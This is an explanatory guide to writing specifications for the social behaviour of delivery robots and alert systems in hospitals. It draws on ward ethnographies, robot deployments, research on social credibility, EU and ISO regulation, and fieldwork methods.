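# How to specify the social behaviour of AI systems in hospitals and other physical settings

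## Why the same system can succeed on one ward and fail on another

AI systems now work in hospitals, care homes and airports alongside people who have their own jobs to do. Some are robots that carry medicines or linen, and others are alerts and screening tools that show messages to nurses. A system's social behaviour is how it goes about its task, including when it speaks, whom it interrupts, where it waits and how much help it needs. A specification is a written statement of what the system must and must not do, precise enough for engineers to build from and test against. Each item in it is called a requirement. What a specification should contain depends on the setting, which is the place where the system works, including its people, roles, routines, rooms and equipment. Settings can differ a good deal between two floors of the same building.

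### One robot, two kinds of ward

In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital that was already using it. They used ethnography, which means studying a group by observing and taking part in its daily life, and recording it in field notes, interviews or video. On the post-partum units, where mothers and newborns stay after a birth, staff made the robot part of their routine and social life. On the medical units, staff resisted the robot and it disrupted their work. The robot was the same and behaved the same way on both kinds of unit. Mutlu and Forlizzi argued that the units' different patients led to differences in workflow, goals, how staff dealt with one another and how they used the space.

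Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot, a box-shaped TUG made by Aethon, was designed to announce its arrival aloud whether or not anyone was free to attend to it. A popular account of the study, *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, quotes a member of the oncology nursing staff who was on the telephone when the robot kept repeating its announcement, and who swore at it and threatened to kick it in the camera. Some colleagues did kick it. One complained that it "just barrels right on" where a person would stand aside for patients. On the post-natal ward, another worker called the same machine "my buddy". Mutlu attributed the difference to the robot's single fixed manner, which happened to suit a relaxed ward but seemed demanding on a busy one. The post-natal success was therefore partly luck, because nobody had designed the robot's behaviour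 for that ward either.

Medical staff also judged that the robot's demands on them outweighed its benefits. *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the study, explains why. The robot runs at fixed hours, and somebody has to load it. Oncology staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room, so the robot could arrive when no one was there to load it. On the post-natal unit, a member of the maintenance staff was always there with the linen.

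The imbalance is sharper where one group benefits and another bears the burden. For *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) interviewed 26 employees of a Danish hospital that had installed mobile robots in 2016 to spare its kitchen staff from hauling heavy carts through the basement. Porters, who drove trucks through the same hallways, gained nothing from the robots and got stuck behind them. Some switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The sabotage helped undo the benefit for the kitchen staff, of whom eight out of 16 went back to doing the robots' work themselves because they could not rely on the machines.

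Even when staff are willing to help, a delivery robot takes up their time. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated two robots handling transport requests drawn from 33,079 recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg. In their model, a worker walks to the robot, loads it and spends roughly two more minutes on coordination. Another worker receives the item, and someone cleans the robot after it carries a specimen or an instrument. Under a dispatch rule that aimed for punctual deliveries, 46% of robot missions began when every transport worker was busy, compared with 18% when missions were picked at random. This happened even though the rule forecast the staff support each mission would need. Sending a robot only when idle workers could serve it halved the calls to staff and made deliveries more punctual, though mostly because robots went out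 less often. Average lateness was still lowest when people did all the transport. The service times are assumptions, so the percentages describe the simulation and may not match a real hospital. But the mechanism is plausible, because a rule designed only for punctuality does nothing to avoid calling on staff when they are busiest.

On the medical units, traffic and clutter in the robot's path also caused breakdowns. The Danish basement shows how this happens. The hospital had divided its narrow hallways into one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for trucks, but had never formally assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the robots' developers marked robot lanes at the junctions, and the hospital expected the robots to stay in them. The robots left the lanes whenever they had to steer around a porter's truck or a box on the floor, and they stopped when anything came too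 close. The stop was a safety function, but staff who did not know that saw a machine blocking the hallway for no apparent reason.

Evidence from one hospital can't show which of these causes mattered most on the medical units, because a ward with sicker patients is likely to have more urgent calls, fewer free staff and fuller corridors together. Later work does support the general finding. In *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, Georgadarellis, Benjamin, Roberts and colleagues (2026) watched nursing staff for 53 hours in a large New England medical centre and identified 78 barriers to robots and other technology. One unit was a long, narrow hallway with a central station, another was a set of pods, a third was U-shaped and a fourth was spread over two floors. They concluded that staff in one unit may reject a technology that another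 unit in the same organisation welcomes. They saw few robots in use, so they partly inferred this from other equipment, such as scanners, defibrillators and tangled cables. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) likewise states that results from a deployment in one hospital do not carry over to another without comparable workflow and resources.

### How far hospital robots have spread

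Worldwide shipments of professional service robots rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, but that figure covers all industries and does not separate hospitals from warehouses. In the United States, the maker of a delivery robot called Moxi counts nearly 100 deployed robots in more than 25 hospital systems, according to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* Reporters asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they still ran it. Five confirmed that they did and the other nine did not reply, which is weak evidence either way.

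Two hospitals in Washington state, both run by MultiCare, are known to have stopped using Moxi, one in July 2024 and the other in August 2025. Nurses there told Proof News that the robot got lost between floors and once wedged a colleague into the corner of an elevator. They also said that the hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for sending items between floors, and that the robot arrived during contract talks in which nurses were asking for more staff. Better navigation might have resolved the first two complaints, but it would not have affected the contract talks, which were as much a part of the setting as the elevators. Moxi's maker replied that tubes cannot take the bulkier, multi-stop deliveries, and that the early deployments helped it improve how the robot uses elevators.

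Moscow began a pilot in March 2026 with six delivery robots in two hospitals. Moskva News Agency (2026), in *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы*, reported the city government's figures for the first three months: more than 4,500 deliveries, just over 2,000 kilometres travelled and almost 3,000 hours of staff time saved. The time saving looks high, because a person walking at 72 metres a minute, the pace Siwek and Świetlicka assume, would cover the whole distance in under 500 hours.

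Georgadarellis and colleagues cite an overview of 13 reviews that together cover 558 studies of robots in nursing, but they still describe the evidence from real use as limited. They think current robots are better suited to background work than to bedside care. Delivery is background work, yet the TUG that was kicked and the Danish robots that were sabotaged were delivery robots.

A hospital could respond by changing the ward instead of the robot. ChristianaCare, a health system whose nurses observed 89 robot deliveries, leans towards this approach. *Charting nurse led innovation* says that robots need standardised processes to succeed, and that details such as door sensors and elevator access can be "make-or-break". This is surely right for doors and elevators, but the approach has limits where the work itself is hard to standardise. Georgadarellis and colleagues describe nursing as full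 of interruptions, shifting priorities and workarounds.

### What a task description leaves open

A hospital that orders a delivery robot will have a task description, such as "carry these items from the pharmacy to the wards", and perhaps figures for how often the robot arrives and how accurately it recognises obstacles. By those measures, TUG was doing its job on the oncology ward even as the nurse on the telephone swore at it. The nurse was objecting to a breach of a social norm (a shared and often unwritten expectation about how to behave in a given situation), in this case that people do not keep talking at someone who is on a call.

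*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a research roadmap that came out of a British workshop on autonomous systems, gives some reasons why such norms are missing. Developers often specify machine-learning systems by measures of optimisation and efficiency, with no clear link to what the people affected need. In healthcare, historically, nobody has explicitly codified much of the human expertise either, so it is hard even to list what a good system would do. That last point was made about diagnostic software, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to conduct on a ward. A radiologist has textbooks and reference images, whereas knowing when one may speak to a nurse who is preparing medication is mostly habit.

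Accuracy figures can mislead even about how well a system does its task. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite software for detecting COVID-19 in X-ray images that reached high accuracy by exploiting irrelevant features of the data. A sound figure measures only how often an output is correct, not when it arrives, who receives it or what that person has to stop doing to deal with it.

Adding safety rules does not close the gap either. The roadmap gives the example of an automated car in a market square full of people strolling across the road. Waiting until the way ahead is completely clear is safest, but the car may then make very little progress, so creeping forward works better. The Danish robots likewise obeyed a sound safety rule and infuriated everyone behind them. Rules also omit what human readers would take for granted. In another example from the roadmap, the specification of a warehouse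 robot required that it never hit a wall. A program that tries to construct a controller from this rule will report that none exists unless someone adds that walls do not move, because a moving wall could hit the robot.

Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that some developers train a system to match what people do instead of writing requirements for its behaviour. For instance, the only stated aim for a radiology system may be to agree with the expert. They worry that existing workflows depend on people interpreting rules as they go, and that gaps appear once a machine makes the same decisions. The two wards also suggest that a robot that had learned how to behave from post-natal staff would have behaved the same way in oncology, and that without a written requirement nobody could have said what it was doing wrong.

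Suppose a robot brings medication from the pharmacy to a nurses' station, where one nurse is on the telephone and two others are discussing a patient's chart. The instruction "deliver the medication" would allow the robot to announce itself, wait in silence or send a message to the nurse who needs the drug.

### From observation to revision

To choose between them on better grounds than an engineer's guess, a team moves from observation to norm, requirement, mechanism, test and revision. Suppose researchers spend some days at the invented nurses' station, watching what human porters do when they arrive during a call. From many such scenes they infer a norm, such as that nobody interrupts a telephone call for a routine delivery. The team turns this norm into a requirement by wording it so that two readers would agree on whether the robot had kept it: if the delivery is routine and the receiving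 nurse is on the telephone, the robot makes no sound and waits at the side of the station. Engineers then build a mechanism, the sensing and program logic that produces this behaviour, and may discover that the robot cannot tell a telephone call from a face-to-face conversation. The team then tests the robot in that situation. Use on the ward will reveal cases nobody foresaw, such as a twenty-minute call while a patient's tablets sit in the drawer, and the team revises the requirement or goes back to observe.

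Real projects break this chain at different points. The Danish hospital had something close to a requirement, that the robots keep to their marked lanes, but the robots' obstacle avoidance overrode it. The hospital also ran no pilot, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think one might have exposed the problem before the final installation. With TUG, observation came last, after the robot was already at work, but Aethon still used the findings to improve the robot's design, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that even a perfectly safe system may need its specified behaviour revised after a loss of trust.

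How a system reaches people determines what there is to observe. A robot moves among them, so its specification has to cover distance, speed, noise, right of way and visitors in the corridor who never agreed to deal with a robot. Other systems act through staff, such as an eye-screening tool used in Thai clinics and Sepsis Watch, which warns staff at an American hospital of a dangerous reaction to infection. Their social effects come through the person who receives the output and then has to phone a doctor, retake a photograph or explain a result to a patient. Abeywickrama and colleagues likewise list human–robot interaction and AI in healthcare as separate domains. For robots, they stress that human behaviour varies and that a person's intentions are hard to infer; for healthcare AI, they stress the problem of specifying a model whose inner workings nobody can read.

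Delivery robots belong partly to both groups. The hypothetical robot has to get down the corridor without pinning anyone in an elevator, and its arrival at the station adds another demand on a nurse's time, much like an alert.

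## Deciding which places, people and situations the specification must cover

Before observing any wards, the team has to decide which ones to visit, at what hours, and whose work or hospital stay the system will affect. If the team sets this boundary too narrowly, it leaves out people like the Danish porters, who had no use for the robots but met them in the basement every day.

*Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance on AI in healthcare, divides situations into routine operation, emergencies and other exceptional events, and maintenance and inspection. For each, designers should work out what the system and its users have to do, in what order, what information they need and how they will communicate. They should also ask what else the users might be doing at the same time. Asking this would have revealed the problem with TUG making announcements to a nurse who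 was on the telephone.

The invented delivery robot's routine scenario is arriving at the nurses' station. In an emergency, staff might be running down the same corridor with a resuscitation trolley. A robot that stops whenever something comes close, as the Danish ones did, would block their path, so the specification has to define where it should go instead. Maintenance scenarios involve people who are not usually thought of as users, such as the technician who tests the loudspeaker at night and the cleaner who has to get past a robot with a flat battery.

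The York guidance calls for drawing these scenarios from work-as-done, which is how people carry out work in practice, rather than work-as-imagined, which is how procedures or managers describe it. In the Danish basement, the robots were imagined as keeping to their lanes, but in practice trucks and boxes pushed them out. Before fieldwork, though, a team has little except work-as-imagined: a procedure manual, a floor plan and a manager's account of the day. Its first list of scenarios is therefore a set of guesses about where to look, and the team should add to it from observation.

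Choosing wards that differ from each other probably matters more than choosing many. One example requirement in the University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* is that a hospital introduce AI gradually in low-risk areas. That is sensible for patients, but a low-risk ward is likely to be calm, and TUG's success on the post-partum units was a poor guide to how it would do in oncology. A team can start the robot on a calm ward and still observe a busy one before writing the specification. The hours of observation matter too, because a weekday morning won't show the change of shift, the evening visitors or the night, when a spoken announcement that nobody minded at noon wakes a patient.

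The list of people should include more than the robot's users. Besides nurses, the invented robot involves the pharmacy technician who loads it, the porters who share its corridor and the cleaner who wipes it down. Patients and visitors are mostly bystanders, people who meet the system without choosing to use it. The hospital can't train them, and some are confused, deaf or unsteady on their feet. A useful list also records what each person gains from the robot, what extra work it gives them and whether they can refuse that work.

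### Breaking the delivery into goals and plans

Hierarchical Task Analysis, one of two techniques that the York guidance recommends for describing clinical work, starts from a goal and divides it into sub-goals. A plan states how the sub-goals combine: in a fixed order, in any order, or in a loop that runs until some signal appears. The analyst keeps dividing until the steps are elementary or further detail would serve no purpose. For the invented delivery, with only the handover worked out in full, the result might look like this:

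- Goal 0: get the medication from the pharmacy to the nurse who needs it. Plan: do 1 to 4 in order.
- Sub-goal 1: load the robot.
- Sub-goal 2: travel to the ward.
- Sub-goal 3: hand over the medication. Plan: do 3.1, then repeat 3.2 until the nurse is free or the waiting limit runs out, then do 3.3 to 3.5 in order.
  - 3.1: identify the nurse who is to receive it.
  - 3.2: check whether that nurse is free.
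  - 3.3: signal that the robot has arrived.
  - 3.4: unlock the drawer and take out the medication.
  - 3.5: confirm that the drawer is empty.
- Sub-goal 4: leave the station.

The plan for sub-goal 3 contains most of the social behaviour. Once the waiting limit runs out, the robot signals even if the nurse is still on the telephone, so a single limit is unlikely to suit both an overdue antibiotic and tablets for the evening. The analysis also shows that the robot needs some of the nurse's time to finish its task, because the nurse performs step 3.4. Step 3.2 assumes a capability that the robot may not have.

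The tree leaves out everyone else's goals. The nurse's telephone call, the pharmacist's queue and the visitors waiting for the elevator belong to a different tree.

### When ordinary variations combine

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, the other technique in the York guidance, describes a clinical system by what it does. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as "release the order" or "carry the medication to the ward", then examines how the performance of each varies from day to day and how the functions affect one another. In the method's standard form, the analyst records six aspects of each function: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it consumes, what controls it and what time limits it has. One function's output can supply any of the other five aspects of another. "Functional resonance" means an outcome that emerges from everyday variation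 in many functions, even though none has broken down.

Suppose, in the invented hospital, that the pharmacy normally releases a patient's two o'clock dose at 13:40, but releases it at 13:52 when the pharmacist has to query it. The robot's journey takes six minutes, or 12 when visitors fill the elevators. At 14:00 the nurses go into handover, the meeting in which one shift briefs the next. The robot arrives at 13:58 if only the pharmacy is slow and at 13:52 if only the elevators are slow, both in time for the nurse who ordered the dose. When the two delays coincide, it arrives at 14:04, while the nurses are talking, and waits in silence, as its specification requires. The outgoing nurse assumes that a colleague has taken the delivery and goes home without mentioning it, so the incoming nurse doesn't know that the drug is in the drawer.

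Nobody in this story made an unusual mistake, and the robot followed the rule about interruptions, so a list of possible component failures would probably have missed the problem. To fix it, the specification needs another requirement, perhaps that the robot message whoever is now responsible for the patient when a delivery arrives during handover.

The York guidance presents the two techniques as examples and does not rank them. For this purpose, task analysis seems the better place to start because it produces steps that a requirement can refer to. Resonance analysis needs realistic figures for variation, which a team rarely has before observing the work, and the number of combinations grows quickly. It makes sense to save it for the points where several people's work meets, such as the nurses' station.

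### When a social fault becomes a safety fault

Some social faults can harm people directly. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of what caregivers and others in elder care want from robots, distinguishes physical safety, the prevention of harm through contact, from psychological safety, the avoidance of stress and discomfort. The two overlap for frail residents, because a sudden fright could endanger them. Silencing a noisy robot can therefore create a new risk. A robot that waits silently at the side of the nurses' station avoids disturbing a nurse on the telephone, but it may startle a patient who turns round and finds it there.

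A robot's social behaviour can also affect safety indirectly, by changing how willing people are to listen to it. Menon and Holthaus point out in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* (2019) that an assistive robot often reduces a danger only by telling someone about it. It can report that the oven is on, but a person has to switch the oven off. Safety therefore depends on people engaging with the robot, which depends partly on its social credibility, a measure of how well it obeys the social norms of its environment. Reminders that come too often, in a mechanical voice or at a bad moment reduce this credibility. If it falls below a level called the disengagement threshold, people switch the robot off or ignore it, and may then miss an important warning. A user might also mistake a rare safety alert for a malfunction and try to correct the robot instead of the hazard.

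Their remedies give up some routine service so that people still heed urgent alerts. When the robot has little credibility left, it can approach more slowly, lower its volume, show a message on its screen, or come near and wait for the person to start the exchange. It can also postpone offers of food, greetings and appointment reminders. Menon's later guidance page, *Considering human/machine interactions*, adds the option of dropping a non-critical alert altogether. The robot may still break the norms to give an urgent warning, but it loses credibility by doing so. Menon and Holthaus therefore propose a scheduler that weighs the risk of leaving an action undone against the credibility the robot would lose by doing it, the credibility it has left and the importance of its other tasks. At the nurses' station, the robot would make fewer announcements about linen, so that staff still pay attention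 when it reports that a drug needing refrigeration has been in its drawer too long.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 2019 paper is a position paper, and its cases of disengagement come from elsewhere. Drivers wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning that they agreed was useful, and pilots monitored what they had commanded the automation to do instead of what it was doing. In the accompanying experiment, *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* (Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, 2019), 30 people solved Sudoku puzzles in a house while a robot interrupted to report an oven left on, power plugs left on (twice) and a second robot overheating. The hazard warnings were the same for everyone, but for half the participants the robot kept a suitable distance, approached from the front and opened with "Excuse me?" For the other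 half it passed too close, came from behind and opened with "Hey!"

People tended to respond better to the polite robot, most visibly when it repeated the warning about the plugs. Some people with the rude robot got up to look but left the appliance on. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had not expected significance from so small a sample. The questionnaire averages also mostly favoured the polite robot, although the rude one scored slightly higher for warmth. The experiment compared manners within a single session, whereas the argument is about credibility lost over many interruptions. Menon's guidance page therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the link as "demonstrated".

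The way people treated TUG and the Danish robots shows that people do disengage from machines that get in their way, which supports part of the chain. But those robots were making deliveries, and nobody has shown that staff went on to miss a safety warning.

Engineers also cannot yet calculate the disengagement threshold. In *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?* (2021), Holthaus says it is not entirely clear how to quantify social credibility. His examples have also changed. In the 2019 argument, a badly timed interruption reduces credibility, but in the 2021 paper, a robot that interrupts a conversation can be credible but unacceptable. People also disagree about when to interrupt. In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), two human operators decided when a robot should interrupt, and one was more cautious than the other despite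 similar instructions. A team can still act on the argument without a credibility score by listing "staff ignore the urgent alert" as a hazard and tracking how often staff answer alerts, how long they take and how often they mute the robot.

### What standards and laws fix in advance

Laws and technical standards already settle some of what a team has to write in the specification. Which of them apply depends on what the system is. For example, a delivery robot is machinery, while software that warns of sepsis is normally a medical device in the European Union.

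The main European law for the robot is the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. Where relevant, an autonomous machine whose behaviour changes through learning must respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and must tell its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do. Operators include people who clean or move the machine, but not visitors in the corridor. The regulation also covers psychological stress where people and machines share a space.

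*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act so that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery such as the robot. The European Commission must instead add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover AI that serves as a safety component, meaning AI that exists to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that detects people so that the robot can stop would qualify, but software that only chooses a convenient moment to announce a delivery would qualify only if its failure could endanger someone. Menon and Holthaus's argument suggests how that might happen.

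The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the amendments left medical devices in the same place in the AI Act. An AI-enabled device that needs outside assessment before sale will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028. High-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products must meet them from 2 December 2027. The Act's requirements about context come largely from its definition of "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A hospital that buys an alert intended for intensive care and runs it on a general ward is using it outside its intended purpose. The amended Act also requires hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into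 account where and on whom staff will use it.

Harmonised standards would make compliance easier, because a high-risk system that follows them counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirements. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Manufacturers of medical devices can work from an older standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical devices* (2015), better known as IEC 62366-1, which sets out a process for making devices safe to use. The process begins with a use specification, which, according to Jama Software's *What Is IEC 62366?*, covers the medical purpose, the patients, the users with their assumed training and abilities, and the environment of use. The manufacturer then identifies possible use errors, describes the scenarios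 in which they could cause harm, and evaluates the design during development and at the end. The standard deals with usability only as it relates to safety, so it doesn't cover an alert that irritates nurses unless someone shows that the irritation leads to error. Guidance for devices that use AI is still at an early stage. *Medical devices* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a committee draft under a project that began in August 2026.

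ISO 13482 is the safety standard for robots outside medicine. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a replacement had reached a final draft by June 2026. According to ISO's *Robotics*, the new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use but not in medical applications. Carrying boxes for a pharmacy is arguably not a medical application, though a hospital should get the manufacturer's view in writing. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has separate clauses on mental stress, people's awareness of the robot, the robot's autonomous decisions and its environmental conditions.

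Two voluntary standards cover ethics in more depth. Under IEEE 7000, published by an international engineering association in 2021, a team describes how and where people will use a system, identifies everyone it affects, asks what they value and turns the answers into requirements. BS 8611:2023 is a British guide to ethical hazards in robotics, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive trust. It treats these much like physical hazards, so the team has to ask who each one might harm and in what circumstances.

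*EHAZOP* (2024) proposes a method for such an analysis in which members of the public can take part. It adapts HAZOP, an established safety technique in which a group applies guide words such as "late", "more" or "other than" to each step of a process. At step 3.3 of the invented delivery, these words would lead the group to consider a robot that signals after the nurse has left, one that signals ten times, and one that announces a patient's medication to a visitor. The last is a breach of privacy, which an analysis of collisions would not find.

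### Grounds for not deploying

Sometimes the right specification is that the hospital should not use the system, or should not use it on a particular ward. The law can require this. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A robot that read irritation in nurses' faces to decide when to approach them would be hard to defend under that exception. The robot could instead get most of the information it needs from a telephone system signal that a line is busy.

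The robot may also lack a capability it needs in that setting. If it cannot reliably get out of the way of a resuscitation team, no wording in the specification will make it safe in a narrow corridor. British law requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, and Menon and Holthaus apply this requirement to assistive robots. If the remaining risk is still intolerable, the hospital should keep the robot out of that corridor or buy a different one.

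Other reasons not to use a robot are matters of judgement. A hospital may already have something simpler, as the MultiCare nurses said of their pneumatic tubes. The robot may create work for people who gain nothing from it and have no spare time, and the hospital may be unwilling to pay for more staff or change their duties. The options compared should include "no robot", since average lateness in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation was lowest when people did all the transport. But without a robot, somebody has to walk to the pharmacy, and if it is a nurse, a patient may have to wait for her.

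These grounds are easier to act on before the hospital has signed a contract. The team can agree at the start which findings would be reason to end the project. If one of them is that no one on the night shift is free to unload the robot, the team can then make sure the fieldwork includes a night shift.

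## Observing how work is done in the setting

Fieldwork lets the team check its first guesses against a record of what happens on a ward. It can involve spending months on a single unit or closely studying a few minutes of video, and the choice affects what the team finds.

### Getting access and consent

A fieldworker needs both permission from whoever runs the place and cooperation from the people who work there. For her doctoral thesis, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (2023), Tornbjerg Eriksen, first author of the Danish basement study, followed 12 mobile robots and 61 staff at three Danish hospital sites, including that basement. Early in the pandemic she approached hospitals without success, until a contact in healthcare robotics started a chain of introductions that led to two assistant kitchen managers. At Odense University Hospital in 2022, the person who controlled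 her access was the technical manager who had built the hospital's two blood-sample robots from a commercial mobile base and spare parts.

He walked her round and introduced her to the staff, who talked to her because they trusted him. Some took her for a technician and asked her to help with faults. One told her that the robots kept stopping, and that two of them often stood face to face, each asking the other to step aside. The employee said nobody could tell the technical manager this, because he thought the robots were fantastic. Tornbjerg Eriksen did not think the association harmed her data, since she heard both good and bad. But we can't tell from one frank employee how many others kept quiet. *Fieldwork for Design*, a tutorial for system designers (Randall and Rouncefield, 2006), lists sponsorship by people with vested interests among the usual access problems. A team would do better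 to be introduced by someone who neither bought nor built the system, and to approach groups outside the sponsor's control, such as porters.

Tornbjerg Eriksen obtained oral consent from participants, blurred faces and left out names, except those of experts who agreed to be named. Getting consent from passers-by is harder. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots in a large European airport with written permission from the airport authority and the consent of the cleaners who guided them. The researchers wore signs saying they were recording for research, put a similar sign on the robot and turned the camera away from anyone who seemed uncomfortable. They did not ask the many hundreds of passengers for consent, because it was impractical and their guidelines did not require it in a public place. This exemption is harder to justify in a hospital corridor,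 where footage of someone outside a clinic can reveal that they are a patient. Written notes may be the better choice there.

In Odense, the technical manager also lent Tornbjerg Eriksen a lab coat, so that she could "look like a doctor" and walk around without anyone asking questions. But a patient who mistakes an observer for a doctor has no chance to object to being observed. A badge reading "researcher" would solve the problem.

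### Where to stand and what to write down

The team should observe at least one night, one weekend day and several shift changes, as well as day shifts. Where the observer should stand depends on the space. In a long airport hallway, Brown and colleagues had to walk close to the robot to see anything, while in an open hall they could watch the whole scene from one place. For one session they fixed a 360-degree camera to the robot so they could stay further away.

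Tornbjerg Eriksen spent days shadowing robots, following each one through its work. Sometimes she came so close that the robot's sensors detected her and it stopped, so she caused some of the stops she was there to record. She also sat still in corridors and a laboratory, where she saw robots waiting with flashing lights while staff failed to notice them. She would have missed this if she had only followed moving robots.

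At the invented nurses' station, which has no robot yet, the team could shadow a porter for one shift to see how a person handles a delivery to someone who is busy. They could then shadow a nurse for another shift to see how many other interruptions compete with that delivery for the nurse's attention.

Notes are most useful when they describe events. Suppose the observer at the station writes: "10:42. Porter arrives with sealed bag. Nurse on telephone. Porter stops two metres away, holds up bag, waits. Nurse points to counter. Porter puts bag down, leaves. Nobody speaks." The note supports the norm about not interrupting calls, but it also shows that the porter silently made the delivery visible. A robot that only waited silently at the side of the station would not do this, so the team might add a light or a screen. If the observer had written "porters are considerate about telephone calls",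 the team would not know about the raised bag. Notes are too general if a colleague can't reconstruct any scene from them.

One of Tornbjerg Eriksen's notes describes a laboratory worker loading samples into the robot, shouting to ask whether anyone else has something for it, hearing "NO!" and sending the robot off. This suggests that staff had added a step, checking with colleagues before each departure. She jotted down a few words on the spot and wrote some of the notes out in full later. The thesis distinguishes descriptive notes from methodological notes, about how the researcher collected the data, and analytic notes, about what the data might mean. Keeping these apart makes it easier to see later which parts were interpretation.

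Video captures glances, gestures and exact timing, and the team can check an interpretation by playing the recording back to the people in it. Randall and Rouncefield recommend video for fixed locations and for places where nobody has time to stop and explain. They also warn that the equipment will fail at some point, that background noise is a problem, that people worried about confidentiality won't welcome a camera, and that someone has to watch all the footage.

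### Seven months in an intensive care unit

Long fieldwork is most useful where people coordinate their work in ways they no longer notice. *Sociotechnical Requirements Analysis for Clinical Systems* (Reddy, Pratt and colleagues, 2003) studied a 20-bed surgical intensive care unit in a large American teaching hospital. The unit had used an electronic patient record called CareVue for more than nine years. One researcher observed the unit for about seven months in 2000 and 2001 and held 30 semi-formal interviews and many informal ones. The team also read policies and meeting notes.

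Reddy and colleagues found that people using patient records were often looking for information about one another, and they traced this through the giving of medication. After a doctor wrote an order, a nurse or pharmacist entered it in a detailed medication record. The pharmacist checked the order and added an electronic signature, so the nurse knew that someone had vetted the drug and the dose. The nurse then worked from a list of the shift's doses in time order. Doctors used a summary chart to follow the patient's treatment and to check that nurses were giving the drugs as ordered.

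Reddy and colleagues drew two requirements from this. People need awareness, which means seeing what others are doing and using it as context for their own work, and coordination, which means fitting their different activities together. CareVue supported coordination by giving each profession its own view of the same data. If a pharmacist put a drug on hold, the hold also appeared on the nurse's list and the doctor's chart. A designer who had asked each profession what it wanted on its screen might have produced three good screens without realising that a change on one had to appear on the others.

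Both requirements apply to the invented delivery robot. In the handover scenario, the incoming nurse did not know a drug was waiting in the drawer. If the delivery appeared on the medication list that nurses already read, she would not depend on a colleague remembering to mention it.

The study is limited as evidence for long fieldwork because the researchers did not build a second system from the requirements they identified to see whether it worked better. They identified those requirements by looking at how people used CareVue, which was already a success. They acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not always produce better requirements.

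The observation took seven months and covered only one of the hospital's nine intensive care units. A long study can also finish after the engineers have made their main decisions, and Randall and Rouncefield note that fieldwork contributes less and less to the design as it goes on. They also mention the risk of "going native", in which an observer who has become one of the team may stop noticing what the team takes for granted. However, Reddy and colleagues cite early software research in which fixing an error during maintenance cost almost 200 times as much as catching it at the requirements stage. The figure is decades old and comes from software in general, but it is also expensive to fix a robot after staff have come to hate it.

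### Expectations and practice in a Danish basement

Tornbjerg and Kanstrup did their fieldwork in May 2020, about four years after the robots arrived. They interviewed employees, observed two robots at work, and took tours led by kitchen staff, who explained at each stop what they did there and whether a robot took part. They sorted the transcripts, notes, photographs and video into 64 codes and then 12 themes.

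The staff had expected a "plug-and-play" machine that would fit in with their pace and routines. They left boxes on the floor without realising that a blocked robot might wait there while its battery ran down. A tablet showed where the robots were but not their tasks or progress. The kitchen staff ended up looking after the robots, which were supposed to reduce their workload.

According to the thesis, the kitchen was on another floor, and a robot with a cart attached was too big for the elevators. Kitchen staff therefore took each cart down to the basement, a robot pulled it along the hallway, and another member of staff usually took it up to its destination. Each trip needed two handovers, which a specification for "transporting carts" could easily leave out. A team that observed this could require the robot to show why it has stopped and whom to call, and the hospital to have someone keep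 the hallway clear.

The researchers found participants through snowball sampling, in which participants refer other people to the study. This is quick, but it can limit a study to one circle of colleagues. Of the 26 people interviewed, 16 worked in the kitchen. A team that wants to know why porters sabotage a robot should recruit porters separately.

### Short visits with a checklist

Few hospital projects can wait seven months for a specification. *Moving Out from the Control Room* (Hughes, King and colleagues, 1994) describes four ways to use fieldwork in system development. One is "quick and dirty" ethnography, a brief study to inform designers. The others are fieldwork that runs alongside development, fieldwork that evaluates design decisions, and re-examining earlier studies. According to Randall and Rouncefield, a quick study gives designers a general but informed sense of the setting.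 It helps them decide what the project should cover and identify issues that could make a system unacceptable, but it gives them less information about the details of the design.

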